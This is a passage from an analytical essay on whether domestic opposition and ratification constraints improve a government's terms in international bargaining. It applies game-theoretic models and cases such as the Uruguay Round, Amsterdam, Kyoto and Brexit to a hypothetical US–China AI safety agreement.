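The foreign side may not know the legislature's minimum either. Suppose China makes one final offer, and the legislature's minimum is either 50 or 70. China gains the difference between the deal and its limit of 80. An offer of 70 is certain to pass and brings China 10. An offer of 50 brings China 30 if the minimum is 50, and nothing if it is 70.

If *p* is the probability that the legislature needs 70, an offer of 50 is worth 30 × (1 − *p*) to China on average, compared with 10 for an offer of 70. China therefore risks offering 50 if it thinks *p* is below two thirds, and offers 70 if it thinks *p* is higher.

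If *p* is one half, China offers 50 and the legislature rejects the offer half the time, even though both countries would have preferred a deal at 70 to no deal. If the legislators who need 70 could prove it, China would offer 70 and the agreement would pass. Credible criticism would then improve the offer and prevent a breakdown.

But legislators who need only 50 would also like 70, so they have a reason to complain as loudly as those who need 70. If every legislature complains regardless of what it needs, China learns nothing from the complaints and still offers 50.

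The signal can still work when some legislatures bluff, but a little more bluffing can make honest criticism useless too. Imagine 100 such negotiations. In 50 of them the legislature is tough, meaning that it needs 70, and it criticises the draft. If 20 of the other 50 legislatures also criticise the draft, 50 of the 70 critics, or 71 percent, are tough, so China offers all the critics 70. If 30 of them do, 50 of the 80 critics, or 62.5 percent, are tough. China then goes back to offering 50, and all 50 tough legislatures reject it.

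Criticism is more believable if abandoning it would hurt the critic politically. A senator's vote for a resolution demanding on-site inspection is more believable than an anonymous complaint to a reporter, because the senator would have to explain to voters any later vote for a treaty without inspection.

Honest criticism can also make the terms worse. Suppose China thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the legislature needs 70 to approve a deal, and so offers 70. If China then learns that tough legislatures always speak up, it will take silence as a sign that 50 is enough. A country with a moderate legislature would then be offered 50, whereas it would have been offered 70 if China could not tell moderate legislatures from tough ones.

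The case for speaking out is therefore strongest when the foreign government underestimates the resistance at home. Putnam's evidence suggests that governments often misjudge each other's domestic politics, but it doesn't show whether they usually underestimate or overestimate resistance.

### Legislatures that are too hawkish, and constraints on both sides

In trade talks, a hawkish legislature is one that wants more protection for domestic industries than the executive does. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, find that an executive can point to such a legislature to win larger concessions from abroad, but only if the legislature is not too hawkish. The agreement also becomes more protectionist as the two branches' preferences diverge. A president who wants open markets may therefore disagree with the legislators whose resistance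 helped win concessions about whether the resulting terms are better.

Adding an election to the model weakens the conjecture further. The executive now has to guess what the legislature will want. In the running example, a president might negotiate a deal at 55 for a legislature that needs 50, then face a new legislature that needs 65. When the branches are further apart, ratification is more likely to fail and the executive has less influence over the foreign country. Elections can also constrain the executive when there is no vote on the agreement, which is the usual case according to Melnick and Smith's *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023).

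The voting rule matters as well as the legislators' views. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) model two groups that bargain over a fixed surplus, each with its own rule for approving the result. A group's total share rises with the size of the majority it requires, but does not depend on the size of the group. On this reasoning, the US should get better terms under the Senate's two-thirds rule than it would under a simple majority.

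The University of Utah's *Rules for Effective Inter-Group Bargaining* illustrates the result with a treaty between the United States and Mexico. Mexico might have gained by offering terms that suited Texas and hurt California. But the treaty needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators at the time, which limited how far Mexico could play the states against each other. China would face the same obstacle if it offered terms that suited some American companies at the expense of others. However, the model assumes that everyone wants a share of the surplus, so it leaves out senators who would prefer no deal.

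Foreign leaders have domestic constraints too. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, models both negotiators as constrained, whereas most earlier models constrained only one. If one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the side with the high constraint gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other side gets a worse one. This is still Schelling's result, but the advantage depends on how a country's constraint compares with its opponent's.

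In the running example, if the Chinese military would block any deal above 75, an agreement at 65 could still pass. But if the military would block anything above 60 and the American legislature insists on 65, no deal can pass in both countries, even though both governments would have been content with 55.

China might also find it hard to prove that such a limit exists. Schelling noted that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to bind themselves through public opinion. American senators vote and speak in public, whereas outsiders know much less about disagreements within the Chinese leadership. A Chinese negotiator who truthfully said that 60 was the limit could seem to be bluffing, and the senators might hold out for 65 and get nothing.

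Tarar finds that when the sides lack information about each other, the outcome can be the opposite of what Schelling predicted. For example, if China makes the final offer of 50 because it thinks a tough legislature is unlikely, a country whose legislature needs only 50 gets a deal, but one whose legislature really needs 70 does not. In Tarar's model, delay can also leave both sides worse off than if neither had a constraint. This problem is common in bargaining under uncertainty, because a negotiator may have no better way to prove that a constraint is real than to keep refusing offers while both countries go without an agreement. Even with incomplete information, however, a high constraint can still be an advantage.

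If domestic constraints reliably helped negotiators, leaders would want more of them. *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining* (Mo 1995) examines when a negotiator would choose to give someone at home a veto. The choice depends on what the foreign country knows and how closely the veto holder's preferences match the negotiator's. The negotiator will not grant the veto if the foreign country is unsure what the negotiator wants and the veto holder's preferences differ too much from the negotiator's.

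American presidents do not seem eager to use the Senate as leverage either, since they make the great majority of international agreements in forms other than Senate-approved treaties. Many of these agreements are routine, so this is only weak evidence about bargaining, but it suggests that presidents often care more about concluding an agreement quickly than about any extra concessions a Senate vote might win.

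### Legislators who reject a good offer to get a better one

The example so far assumes that the legislature accepts any deal it prefers to no deal. A legislature that needs only 50 can then never do better than the 55 that the governments would have agreed on without it. *Strategic Ratification* (Humphreys 2007) drops this assumption. A rejection often leads to new negotiations, so legislators might turn down a deal they prefer to no deal because they expect a better one.

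In Humphreys's model, two negotiators take turns making offers. Once they agree, a ratifier at home approves the deal or sends them back for another round. Everyone prefers any possible deal to permanent failure and would rather have a given deal sooner than later. Under Putnam's approach, the ratifier would be irrelevant here because it would approve whatever the negotiators brought home.

Humphreys finds that the ratifier usually matters. If it would rather wait a round for one negotiator's offer than accept the other's immediately, both negotiators have to adjust. In most cases, this benefits the negotiator whose offers the ratifier prefers and hurts the other. The effect is larger when the ratifier is more patient.

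Humphreys works this out for two negotiators dividing a dollar, and the same formula applies to the range from 30 to 80. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of either government's share by 10 percent, and China makes the first offer. Without a ratifier, the United States gets about 47 percent of the gains, for a deal at about 54. If a legislature must also approve the deal, and it receives a small part of whatever the United States gains and loses only 1 percent from each round of delay, China has to bargain as if it faced the legislature directly. The American share then rises to about 91 percent, for a deal at about 75.

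That is a very large effect, and it depends on assumptions that an AI agreement might not meet. The legislature has to be much more patient than the president. Such patience is plausible in a party that expects to win the next election, but less so in senators who fear that every month without an agreement makes an accident more likely. Both governments also have to believe that talks would resume after a rejection. If a failed vote would end the talks, the legislature can only choose between the draft and no agreement.

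The argument works only if the legislature also cares how the two countries divide the gains. If legislators received none of the American share, they would have no reason to prefer an American offer to a Chinese one, and China could ignore them. Senators who cared only about data-centre jobs in their own states might be nearly as indifferent.

Humphreys also distinguishes between issues on which the governments disagree and those on which they agree. A negotiator gains from having a ratifier with extreme views on a disputed issue. But if the ratifier dissents on something both governments want, the foreign side can win the ratifier's approval with a concession that is of no use to the negotiator.

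For example, the American and Chinese governments might disagree about how many inspectors China should admit, while both want companies to report serious accidents. Senators who demand more inspectors could help the American government get better terms. But if senators object to the reporting rule instead, perhaps because American companies dislike it, China could win their votes by agreeing to weaken that rule, without admitting more inspectors.

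The need for ratification can leave both negotiators worse off. In one of Humphreys's examples, two impatient negotiators largely agree, but a very patient ratifier wants something that neither of them likes. The negotiator making the offer satisfies the ratifier in the way that hurts itself least, but this hurts the other negotiator more. The value of the deal falls from 10 to 9.7 for the negotiator making the offer and from 9 to 8.3 for the other. Humphreys finds such losses only when the negotiators are very impatient and there is little room to vary how they share the gains.

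These results don't settle the general question, because small changes in the assumptions can change the answer. Humphreys discusses a 2005 model by Tarar in which domestic constraints can help a president but hurt a prime minister. In that model, the president benefits from everything the country gains, while the prime minister benefits from what goes to a local constituency. If legislators can reject the deal and still receive something, the prime minister may have to offer them benefits in return for their votes. A constraint can therefore help a country but hurt its negotiator, or the reverse.

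### Leaders who bind themselves in public

A leader without a difficult legislature can try to create a constraint by making a public promise. Schelling compares this to union officials who stir up their members before wage talks. Officials who have convinced members that $2 an hour is easily within reach may lose their positions if they accept $1.60, and the employer knows it. A president who has told voters that any agreement must include on-site inspection can expect to be accused of appeasement for signing one without it.

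The tactic needs publicity, because a leader can retreat without political consequences unless voters know both the original demand and the final result. Schelling therefore expected a government with no public of its own to try to keep the other side's public out of the talks. If both sides feared a stalemate, they might agree to negotiate in secret. This kind of commitment would work poorly for an AI agreement with classified inspection terms, because voters could not check whether the president had kept the promise.

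Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, model leaders who can make public promises before talks begin. A promise brings better terms if breaking it carries a political cost at home. But when both leaders face similar costs, they make high demands that are incompatible with each other.

The range from 30 to 80 shows why they make these promises. Suppose that a leader who breaks a promise loses half a point for every point of retreat, and that the governments otherwise split the gains evenly, allowing for these losses. Without any promises, they agree on 55. If only the president promises to get at least 60, the deal moves to 60. If only the Chinese leader promises to concede no more than 50, it moves to 50.

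If both leaders make their promises, the pressures cancel and the deal is at 55 again, but each leader has retreated by 5 points and loses 2.5. The president ends up with 52.5, which is less than the 55 available if both had kept quiet, but more than the 50 the president would get by keeping quiet while the Chinese leader made a promise. The Chinese leader is in the same position, so both make promises and end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both would like to avoid. Leventoğlu and Tarar see it as a reason for secret negotiations.

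If backing down would hurt the leaders much more, perhaps neither would do it. The president would refuse anything below 60 and the Chinese leader anything above 50, so the talks would deadlock, even though both had once preferred many possible deals to failure.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023) gives some reason to expect a better outcome between governments that know each other well. In Dutta's model, as in Schelling's essay, bargainers can commit themselves because making concessions would hurt them, and how firmly they can commit depends on what they have demanded. Familiar bargainers reach agreement immediately, although the model also has equilibria in which agreement is delayed. The United States and China have long experience of bargaining over trade but much less over AI, so it isn't clear that they would count as familiar.

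An opposition might make a president's promise more credible by threatening to attack any retreat from it. Trager and Vavreck's experiments suggest that it may have little power to do this. If the opposition did make it harder for the president to back down, it would increase the risk of deadlock as well as the president's leverage. Both leaders could gain from agreeing to avoid public demands, but that is different from asking one country's opposition to keep quiet while the other country's leader keeps making promises.

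### Safety as a shared good

In his essay, Schelling set out to explain how two sides divide a gain when more for one means less for the other. He deliberately left out bargaining in which the sides look for changes that benefit both. Negotiating an agreement to prevent AI accidents involves both kinds of bargaining, because each country's precautions also protect the other.

Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, reviews simple models of this kind of problem. If the total effort is fixed, two governments bargain only over how to divide it, and the Schelling conjecture can apply much as before. If they also negotiate the total, a reluctant legislature may lower it.

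In a numerical version of Harstad's basic model, each unit of safety effort by either country gives each country 10 points, and a country that makes *x* units loses *x*²/2 points. Without an agreement, each government stops at 10 units, because the next unit would lose its country more than the 10 points it gains. If both governments also count the benefit to the other country, each makes 20 units and is 50 points better off than without an agreement.

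Suppose the American legislature scores each unit of American effort 6 points lower than the president does. By its scoring, a treaty with 20 units from each country leaves the United States 10 points worse off than no treaty, so the legislature would vote no. The two governments then have to find another deal. Nash bargaining, a standard way to predict which one they choose, picks the deal with the largest product of the two governments' gains. Here, that deal has about 19.2 units from the United States and 19.8 from China.

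The legislature has won a concession, so the constraint has worked by Schelling's measure. The president's gain over no agreement rises from 50 to about 55 points, while China's falls to about 44. But total effort drops from 40 units to about 39, so both countries get slightly less of the safety the agreement was supposed to provide than they would have without the legislature.

This pattern holds more widely in models of bargaining over shared goods such as a stable climate. A ratification requirement does not raise contributions above what the governments would have agreed on without it. A legislature more reluctant than its government can lower the total, but one that wants more safety than its government has no corresponding power to raise it, because it still prefers a weak agreement to none and so votes yes. It could raise the total only by rejecting the weak agreement, as Humphreys's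 ratifier does, and relying on the governments to return with a stronger one. That would be dangerous if the talks might not resume.

Reluctance can also make an agreement harder to keep. In Harstad's model, the more burdensome a country finds its contribution, the more likely detection must be for it to comply. A country that won a smaller burden because its politicians strongly opposed taking one on might still be more tempted to cheat.

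The effect could depend on what the legislators ask for. In the example, the American legislature would also have accepted 20 units from the United States and 21 from China, for a total of 41. The governments have no reason to choose that deal if any deal that satisfies the legislature will do. But if the legislators publicly insisted on 21 units from China, without asking for a smaller American contribution, China would still prefer that deal to none. Senators who demand stricter Chinese precautions or better inspections might therefore make both countries safer, if China can meet the demand. If they instead oppose an agreement because it restricts American companies too much, the easiest way to win their votes is to restrict those companies less, and China would then probably do less too.

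## Tests of both arguments in trade, climate and European negotiations

Researchers have tested the Schelling conjecture mostly on trade talks and on bargaining inside the European Union (EU), where positions and voting rules are well documented. Most of these tests measure how hard it would be to get an agreement approved at home. Very few record what the opposition said during the talks, so the tests provide more evidence about the value of a domestic constraint than about the value of the opposition keeping quiet.

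### Why the record is hard to read

Critics tend to speak up when a draft is already bad. Suppose half of all drafts score 40 on the scale from 0 to 100 and half score 60. The opposition criticises only the drafts at 40, and its criticism always adds 5 points. The criticised deals then end at 45 and the others at 60. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that criticism lowers a country's score by 15 points, when it actually raises it by 5.

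Governments also avoid talks they expect to fail, so the record of negotiations omits agreements that demanding legislatures prevented. Suppose 30 governments have very demanding legislatures, and the foreign side could meet the demands of only 10. If the other 20 governments never open talks, the record will contain 10 demanding legislatures, all with good deals, and a demanding legislature will look like a pure advantage.

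Researchers cannot observe the same talks with both a vocal and a silent opposition, so they rely on less conclusive tests. They compare an agreement before and after opponents gained influence over it, compare countries within one negotiation, or check whether a model with domestic constraints predicts outcomes better than one without them.

### The Uruguay Round farm talks

The best before-and-after comparison comes from the Uruguay Round, the world trade negotiations that began in 1986. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000) follow its dispute over farm subsidies in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*.

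In 1987 the United States proposed to end all farm subsidies by 2000. The European Community, which later became part of the EU, would consider only short-term measures. The European Commission negotiated for the Community but needed the member governments' approval, and several of them, led by France, refused to give up export subsidies. The Commission could therefore offer only what the most reluctant member would accept, which was too little for the Americans. A meeting meant to conclude the whole round of trade talks failed in December 1990, and another attempt failed a year later.

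The Community reformed its farm policy in May 1992, which gave its negotiators more freedom. After the United States threatened a trade war over oilseeds, the two sides reached the Blair House agreement that November. The Community agreed to cut the volume of its subsidised exports by 21 percent over six years, and its spending on them by 36 percent.

France denounced the agreement at once. Farmers protested violently, the deal became a central issue in the French election of March 1993, and successive governments threatened a veto. In September the member governments agreed to ask for a "clarification" of the deal. They also decided informally to approve the final results by consensus, which restored France's veto. The Americans eventually agreed to reopen the text. Clark and colleagues quote a member of the US delegation who wrote that the French had achieved "a significant watering down"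 of the original deal.

This is good evidence for the Schelling conjecture. The parties and the subject were the same in November 1992 and December 1993, and neither economy had changed much in size, so these factors can't explain why the terms changed. France had strongly opposed the Blair House deal before negotiators signed it, but its veto was weak then and they signed anyway. The terms improved for French farmers after France regained the power to block the deal, so French criticism seems to have mattered much more when a veto backed it.

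The Americans also had a domestic constraint, which hurt them. Congress had promised to vote on the trade deal without amending it, but only until 15 December 1993. As that deadline approached, the US administration preferred to make concessions on farming rather than risk losing the whole round. Unlike a minimum set by the legislature, which lets negotiators hold out, a deadline can force them to hurry.

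Clark and colleagues also report statistical evidence from a 1997 dissertation by Duchesne on cases in which the United States used Section 301, a law for retaliating against unfair trade practices. American negotiators did worse against governments that faced more institutional constraints at home. For example, they had more success with Japan, where a majority government faces no institutional veto, than with the EU.

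The contrast between Japan and the EU is hard to interpret, though. On a measure that adjusts for the size of each economy, the United States was about as sensitive to an interruption of trade as the EU, but only a quarter as sensitive as Japan. The EU may have resisted American pressure because an interruption would have hurt both sides about equally. The formal cases are also a selected group of disputes. Clark and colleagues think governments settled or dropped most disputes with a predictable outcome before the United States opened a case.

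### The Amsterdam treaty

In 1997 the EU's 15 governments negotiated the Treaty of Amsterdam, which changed the EU's powers and procedures. They were nervous about ratification because Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty, Maastricht, in a 1992 referendum. *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002) compares how the 15 countries fared.

The draft contained 79 issues, such as new rights for citizens and common rules on asylum. The governments changed the existing rules on 40 of them and dropped the other 39. Hug and König took each government's position from records that the European Parliament had compiled. For each national parliament, they identified the party whose votes would decide ratification under that country's rules, and estimated its views from a survey of its supporters. They then counted the policy areas in which the government, the deciding party or both preferred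 to leave things as they were.

A government's gain was measured by how much closer the final treaty was to its wishes than the draft had been, with one point for each issue. A government gained about 5.7 points for each policy area in which only its parliament preferred no change, and about 5.9 points for each area in which only the government did. It gained about 11.6 points for each area in which both preferred no change, almost exactly the sum of the two.

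The figure of 5.7 is the most relevant to the Schelling conjecture because it describes governments that were more willing than their parliaments to change the rules. It comes from a regression with only 15 countries and rests on the assumption that every issue was equally important to every government. It is still fairly direct evidence that a reluctant parliament can help its government.

However, the ranking of winners depends on the starting point. Compared with the draft, Britain gained about 28 points and Belgium lost about 8. Compared with having no treaty, Belgium gained about 29 points and Britain only about 1. The draft was very ambitious, so governments that disliked it could gain a lot by deleting parts of it, but the final treaty did little for them. This result offers some encouragement to an opposition that wants to remove a clause from an AI agreement, but not to senators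 who want China to accept stricter inspections, because they need to add to the agreement.

Hug and König measured voting rules and the opinions of party supporters, so their scores don't reflect how much a parliament criticized the talks while they were under way. The governments had also circulated drafts widely and tried hard to avoid domestic debates. If reluctant parliaments did improve the terms at Amsterdam, they apparently did so without much public criticism, because the negotiators already had a good idea of what each parliament would accept.

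König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, study the same negotiation and add questions about the EU's institutions and procedures. In their bargaining model, a country with more domestic constraints can hold out longer. They compare this model's predictions with those of a model that has no domestic constraints and in which one actor proposes a text that the others can only accept or reject.

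On policy issues such as employment and the environment, the best prediction with constraints missed the actual treaty by 0.70 units, and the best prediction without them missed it by 1.24. On institutional issues in the same talks, the model without constraints did slightly better, with an error of 1.01 units against 1.09.

Denmark ended up closer to its preferred outcome than any other country on both sets. It needed either five sixths of its parliament or a referendum to approve the treaty, and its voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. König and Slapin also find that a reluctant parliament helped governments that were only moderately keen on integration, such as Austria's and Denmark's, but not governments that were much keener than their parliaments, such as France's. This matches Milner and Rosendorff's prediction that a legislature can be too hawkish to help its government,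 but the finding rests on a handful of countries.

*Explaining the Treaty of Amsterdam* (Moravcsik and Nicolaïdis, 1999) offers a simpler explanation for some of this. It argues that the treaty reflected what governments wanted on each issue, after pressure from voters and interest groups had shaped those wishes. On this view, Danish negotiators resisted because their government agreed with the sceptics, and the threat of a failed ratification added little. Hug and König's separate figure for parliaments counts against this view, but a government's stated position may already include its guess about what parliament will accept. Slapin (2006) criticises earlier studies for proposing competing explanations of such treaties without testing them against one another.

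### Ordinary EU legislation

A treaty negotiation like Amsterdam happens only every few years, whereas the Council bargains over legislation all the time. *Nash versus Schelling?* (Bailer and Schneider 2006) uses the Council's legislative decisions to compare the standard Nash bargaining model with several versions that add domestic constraints.

The versions with constraints do not predict outcomes much better than standard bargaining models. The most accurate one combines institutional constraints, such as the need for parliamentary approval, with ideological differences. The versions that use ideology alone, or that count a government as constrained when a threat occurs, predict rather poorly. Threats are the closest measure to loud opposition, so this is some evidence against the idea that loud opposition wins concessions. But weak governments may make the most threats, in which case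 the measure would predict poorly even if threats helped.

Bailer and Schneider illustrate the conjecture with a dispute about chocolate. Belgium, France and the Netherlands fought a proposal to let manufacturers across the EU use vegetable fats other than cocoa butter. Belgian and French chocolate makers lobbied hard, and French ones demonstrated during a session of the European Parliament. With this domestic pressure behind them, the two countries delayed the law for many years but won only a modest improvement in its terms. The final law allowed up to six vegetable fats and kept the exceptions for British and Irish milk chocolate that the critics had attacked. The European Parliament added a requirement that the fats come from developing countries, which helped some of France's and Belgium's traditional trading partners.

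Schneider, Finke and Bailer's *Bargaining Power in the European Union* compares models on 66 EU decisions and finds that the best one accounts for how much each participant cares about the issue. A noisy opposition might help its government by convincing others that an issue matters a lot at home, but the comparison does not test this.

### Leaders who try to tie their own hands

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), edited by Peter Evans, Harold Jacobson and Robert Putnam, contains eleven studies of how leaders handled domestic constraints in negotiations over security, trade, human rights and International Monetary Fund lending. In the concluding chapter, Evans reports that leaders seldom tried to limit their own freedom to make a deal and seldom gained much when they did. They more often tried to preserve that freedom. Hug and König observe that these cases provided hardly any general support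 for the simple version of Putnam's hypothesis about domestic constraints.

One of the studies, by John Odell, covers two American trade disputes of the mid-1980s. The United States had more success against the European Community over animal feed than against Brazil over its protected computer industry. Clark and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the bigger economy doesn't always win. But it also fits poorly with their own explanation, because the Community had many member governments that could resist a deal.

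Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that states making military threats prefer to stay flexible, and avoid making it impossible or very damaging for themselves to back down. A state that has tied its hands this way might have to fight a catastrophic war. A failed negotiation is usually less dangerous, so leaders may be more willing to bind themselves in trade or arms talks than in a military crisis.

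This reluctance shows that leaders either expect to gain little from binding themselves or don't think the gain is worth the risk. It is weaker evidence against the idea that constraints imposed by opponents help leaders negotiate. A president who would never ask the Senate to set tougher conditions may still get better terms when it does.

### The Byrd–Hagel resolution and Kyoto

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on limits to greenhouse gas emissions, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The resolution opposed any agreement that would set new emission limits for rich countries without also setting specific limits for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy.

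The resolution was not legally binding, but it is hard to imagine a clearer warning, since not one senator had voted against these conditions.

The Kyoto Protocol did not meet the main condition, because it set no emissions limits for developing countries. It required the United States to bring its average emissions for 2008–2012 to 7 percent below the 1990 level, with targets of 8 percent for the EU and 6 percent for Japan. Negotiators dropped a draft article that would have let developing countries volunteer for limits, because several of those countries objected.

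The American target also became tougher during the talks. In October 1997 President Bill Clinton had proposed only a return to the 1990 level. The final target was 7 points lower, and although new rules for counting gases and forests made the difference smaller in practice, the Senate's warning clearly hadn't weakened the target. The United States did get some things it wanted, including international trading of emission permits and a five-year average instead of annual limits. These made the target cheaper to meet, which partly addressed the Senate's second condition.

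The two results probably differ because different countries had to concede. Other rich countries wanted the United States in the agreement and could accept emissions trading. But only China, India and other developing countries could meet the Senate's main condition. In Berlin in 1995, the United States and other governments had agreed that these talks would not impose new commitments on developing countries. If the Senate rejected the treaty, developing countries would still have no limits on their emissions, so the threat of rejection probably gave them little reason to concede.

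Some foreign governments may also have thought that the Senate would change its position or that a later Senate would be more favorable. The Clinton administration encouraged this hope by signing the protocol in November 1998, but never asked the Senate to approve it. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001 and cited the 95–0 vote as a reason. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States.

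Kyoto is therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that clear, credible conditions are enough to win concessions, but it offers much less support for restraint. If the senators had said nothing in 1997, they would still have had the same objections and votes, and other governments would have had less warning that the United States might not take part.

Resistance in the Senate did affect the terms of a later climate agreement. In the last hours of the 2015 Paris conference, the American delegation objected to text saying that rich countries "shall" adopt emission targets for their whole economies. That word would have created a legal duty, for which the administration expected to need the Senate's approval. The other governments let "should" replace "shall". This concession to a domestic constraint made the agreement less binding.

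### Britain's exit from the European Union

In November 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May's government and the EU agreed on the terms of Britain's departure. The most disputed part was the "backstop", a plan to avoid border checks between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland if the two sides could not find another solution.

The House of Commons rejected the agreement in January 2019 by 432 votes to 202. Two weeks later, it voted for replacing the backstop with unspecified "alternative arrangements". The EU now had proof that the terms could not pass, as the Schelling conjecture requires. In March the EU offered legally binding assurances about the backstop but left the agreement unchanged, and the Commons rejected it again.

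One likely explanation is that members of parliament (MPs) rejected the deal for opposite reasons. Some wanted a cleaner break from the EU, while others wanted closer ties or a second referendum, so the EU could not be confident that any particular concession would produce a majority. The Senate in 1997, by contrast, had agreed on what it wanted.

Boris Johnson replaced May in July and promised to leave on 31 October, with or without a deal. In September opposition parties and 21 Conservative rebels passed a law, often called the Benn Act. It required Johnson to ask the EU for a delay until 31 January 2020 unless MPs approved either a deal or an exit without one by 19 October. Johnson said such a law would make further negotiation impossible, and ministers called it a surrender.

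The kind of constraint Schelling described makes it harder for negotiators to accept a weak deal, whereas the Benn Act made it harder for them to walk away. If the ministers were right, the Act should have worsened the terms or stopped the talks, but the two sides agreed on a revised deal on 17 October, 38 days after it became law.

| Subject | November 2018 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Customs | Under the backstop, the whole United Kingdom shares a customs territory with the EU | Great Britain leaves the EU's customs rules; Northern Ireland applies them to many goods arriving from Great Britain |
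| Rules for goods | Northern Ireland follows many EU rules under the backstop | Northern Ireland follows many EU rules |
| Ending the arrangement | Britain and the EU must both agree | Northern Ireland's Assembly can vote to end the main provisions, with the first vote after four years |
| Labour and environmental standards | Binding commitments for the whole United Kingdom under the backstop | Mostly in a non-binding declaration |
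| Payments to the EU and citizens' rights | Agreed | Essentially unchanged |

Whether the new terms were better depends on what one wanted. They gave Great Britain more freedom to set its own trade policy and the Northern Irish Assembly a vote. The EU also reopened the agreement after saying for months that it would not. But Johnson accepted customs checks on goods crossing from Great Britain to Northern Ireland. The EU had proposed something similar in February 2018, and May had said that no British prime minister could ever agree to it. Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party thought the new terms were worse and voted against them.

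The prediction that talks would become impossible was wrong, and the terms did not clearly get worse. The ministers might still have been partly right. In early October Johnson had proposed that Northern Ireland leave the EU's customs rules completely, and that its Assembly have to consent before the new arrangement began. The EU refused both proposals. It might have accepted one of them if it had been more afraid of an exit without a deal, but there is no way to check this.

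The Benn Act hadn't completely removed that fear either. Johnson insisted publicly that there would be no delay, and any of the other 27 governments could have vetoed one. An election might also soon give Johnson a majority. European leaders who wanted the matter settled still had reasons to reach a deal in October.

Johnson had to ask for the delay because MPs withheld their approval on 19 October. Three days later they supported the revised deal in principle by 329 votes to 299 but refused to rush the legislation through. After the Conservatives won a large majority in December, Parliament passed the legislation, and Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020.

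## Elections and agreements that the next government can leave

An opposition that cannot block an agreement may still win the next election and undo it. In July 2026 the Trump administration agreed to help Saudi Arabia develop civilian nuclear power. The deal will take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it by 13 December. Congress is unlikely to do so because Republicans control both houses until January. The Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey are pressing for a vote anyway. They promise to keep trying to stop the deal or make it more restrictive once their party controls Congress, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The Saudi government therefore has a reason to consider the senators' demands even if they lose this vote.

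*The shadow of the polls* (Smith and Hayes, 1996) models an agreement that lasts only as long as both sides keep supporting it. Governments in the model know when they sign that the terms will affect any later renegotiation.

### How a government leaves

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end treaties. Later presidents have left treaties without asking Congress.

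An agreement's rules can also delay a country's exit. President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. The agreement barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and then required them to wait another year. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after the election that Trump lost, and the United States rejoined within months under President Joe Biden. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year period was over and leaving took only a year.

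A new government may prefer to reopen a deal and use the threat of leaving to get better terms. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) gives the example of Britain and the European Economic Community. A Conservative government took Britain into the Community in 1973. The Labour Party said it opposed membership on the Conservatives' terms, and its 1974 manifesto promised a fundamental renegotiation. Labour won, reopened the talks and obtained concessions in return for staying.

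### A deal that has to survive an election

In *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, Melnick and Smith (2022) work out what a foreign government should demand when the home country may soon have a different leader. In their model, the home country makes a concession, on a scale from 0 to 1, in return for the foreign government's cooperation. For example, the United States might relax some export controls on AI chips if China joined a set of safety rules.

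The possible concessions are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The home country's dove would accept any of them over no deal, while the hawk would accept only 0 or 1/3. The table shows what each deal is worth to each side in one period, using Melnick and Smith's formulas multiplied by 36 to remove fractions. It also shows the concession that follows the election.

| Deal before the election | Value to China | Value to the dove | Value to the hawk | Concession if the dove wins | Concession if the hawk wins |
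|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −36 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 14 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 32 | 2 | −7 | 2/3 | 0 |

A hawk who inherits the deal at 2/3 can credibly threaten to leave, because the deal is worth −7 to the hawk and no deal is worth 0. China then gives up the whole American concession, because an agreement without it is worth 0 to China and no agreement is worth −36. If the hawk inherits a deal at 1/3, the threat isn't credible, because leaving would lose the hawk 5 points, and the deal survives.

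Suppose the periods before and after the election count equally and the deal doesn't affect the vote. A deal at 1/3 brings China 20 points in each period, or 40 in total, whoever wins. A deal at 2/3 brings 32 points before the election and another 32 afterwards only if the dove wins. If *p* is the dove's chance of winning, the deal at 2/3 is worth 32 + 32*p* on average, which is more than 40 only if *p* is above 1/4.

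China settles for 1/3 when the hawkish opposition has more than a 75 percent chance of winning the election. The opposition improves the terms without saying anything during the talks, because it is likely to govern next and would keep a milder deal.

The threshold changes if the period after the election matters more, as it does when the election is soon. Suppose the two parties are equally likely to win. China demands 2/3 if the later period counts less than three times as much as the earlier one, and settles for 1/3 if it counts between three and a little over nine times as much. Above that, China prefers to wait for the election and then get as much as it can from the winner.

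### Voters who look back and voters who look ahead

An agreement may also affect who wins the next election. Melnick and Smith first consider voters who compare the deal they got with no deal. In their numerical example, if these voters value agreements as the hawk does, signing at 2/3 lowers a dovish president's chance of re-election by about 19 percentage points, while signing at 1/3 raises it by about 14.

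A dove who wants to stay in office may therefore refuse 2/3, even though the dove would accept it on its merits. China also becomes more cautious, demanding 2/3 only if the dove would otherwise have at least a 44 percent chance of winning, because the demand makes a hawk's victory more likely. Schelling attributed a similar effect to domestic constraints, but here no legislature has to approve anything. If the voters value agreements as the dove does, signing at 2/3 gains the president about 6 points, and China can demand it more often.

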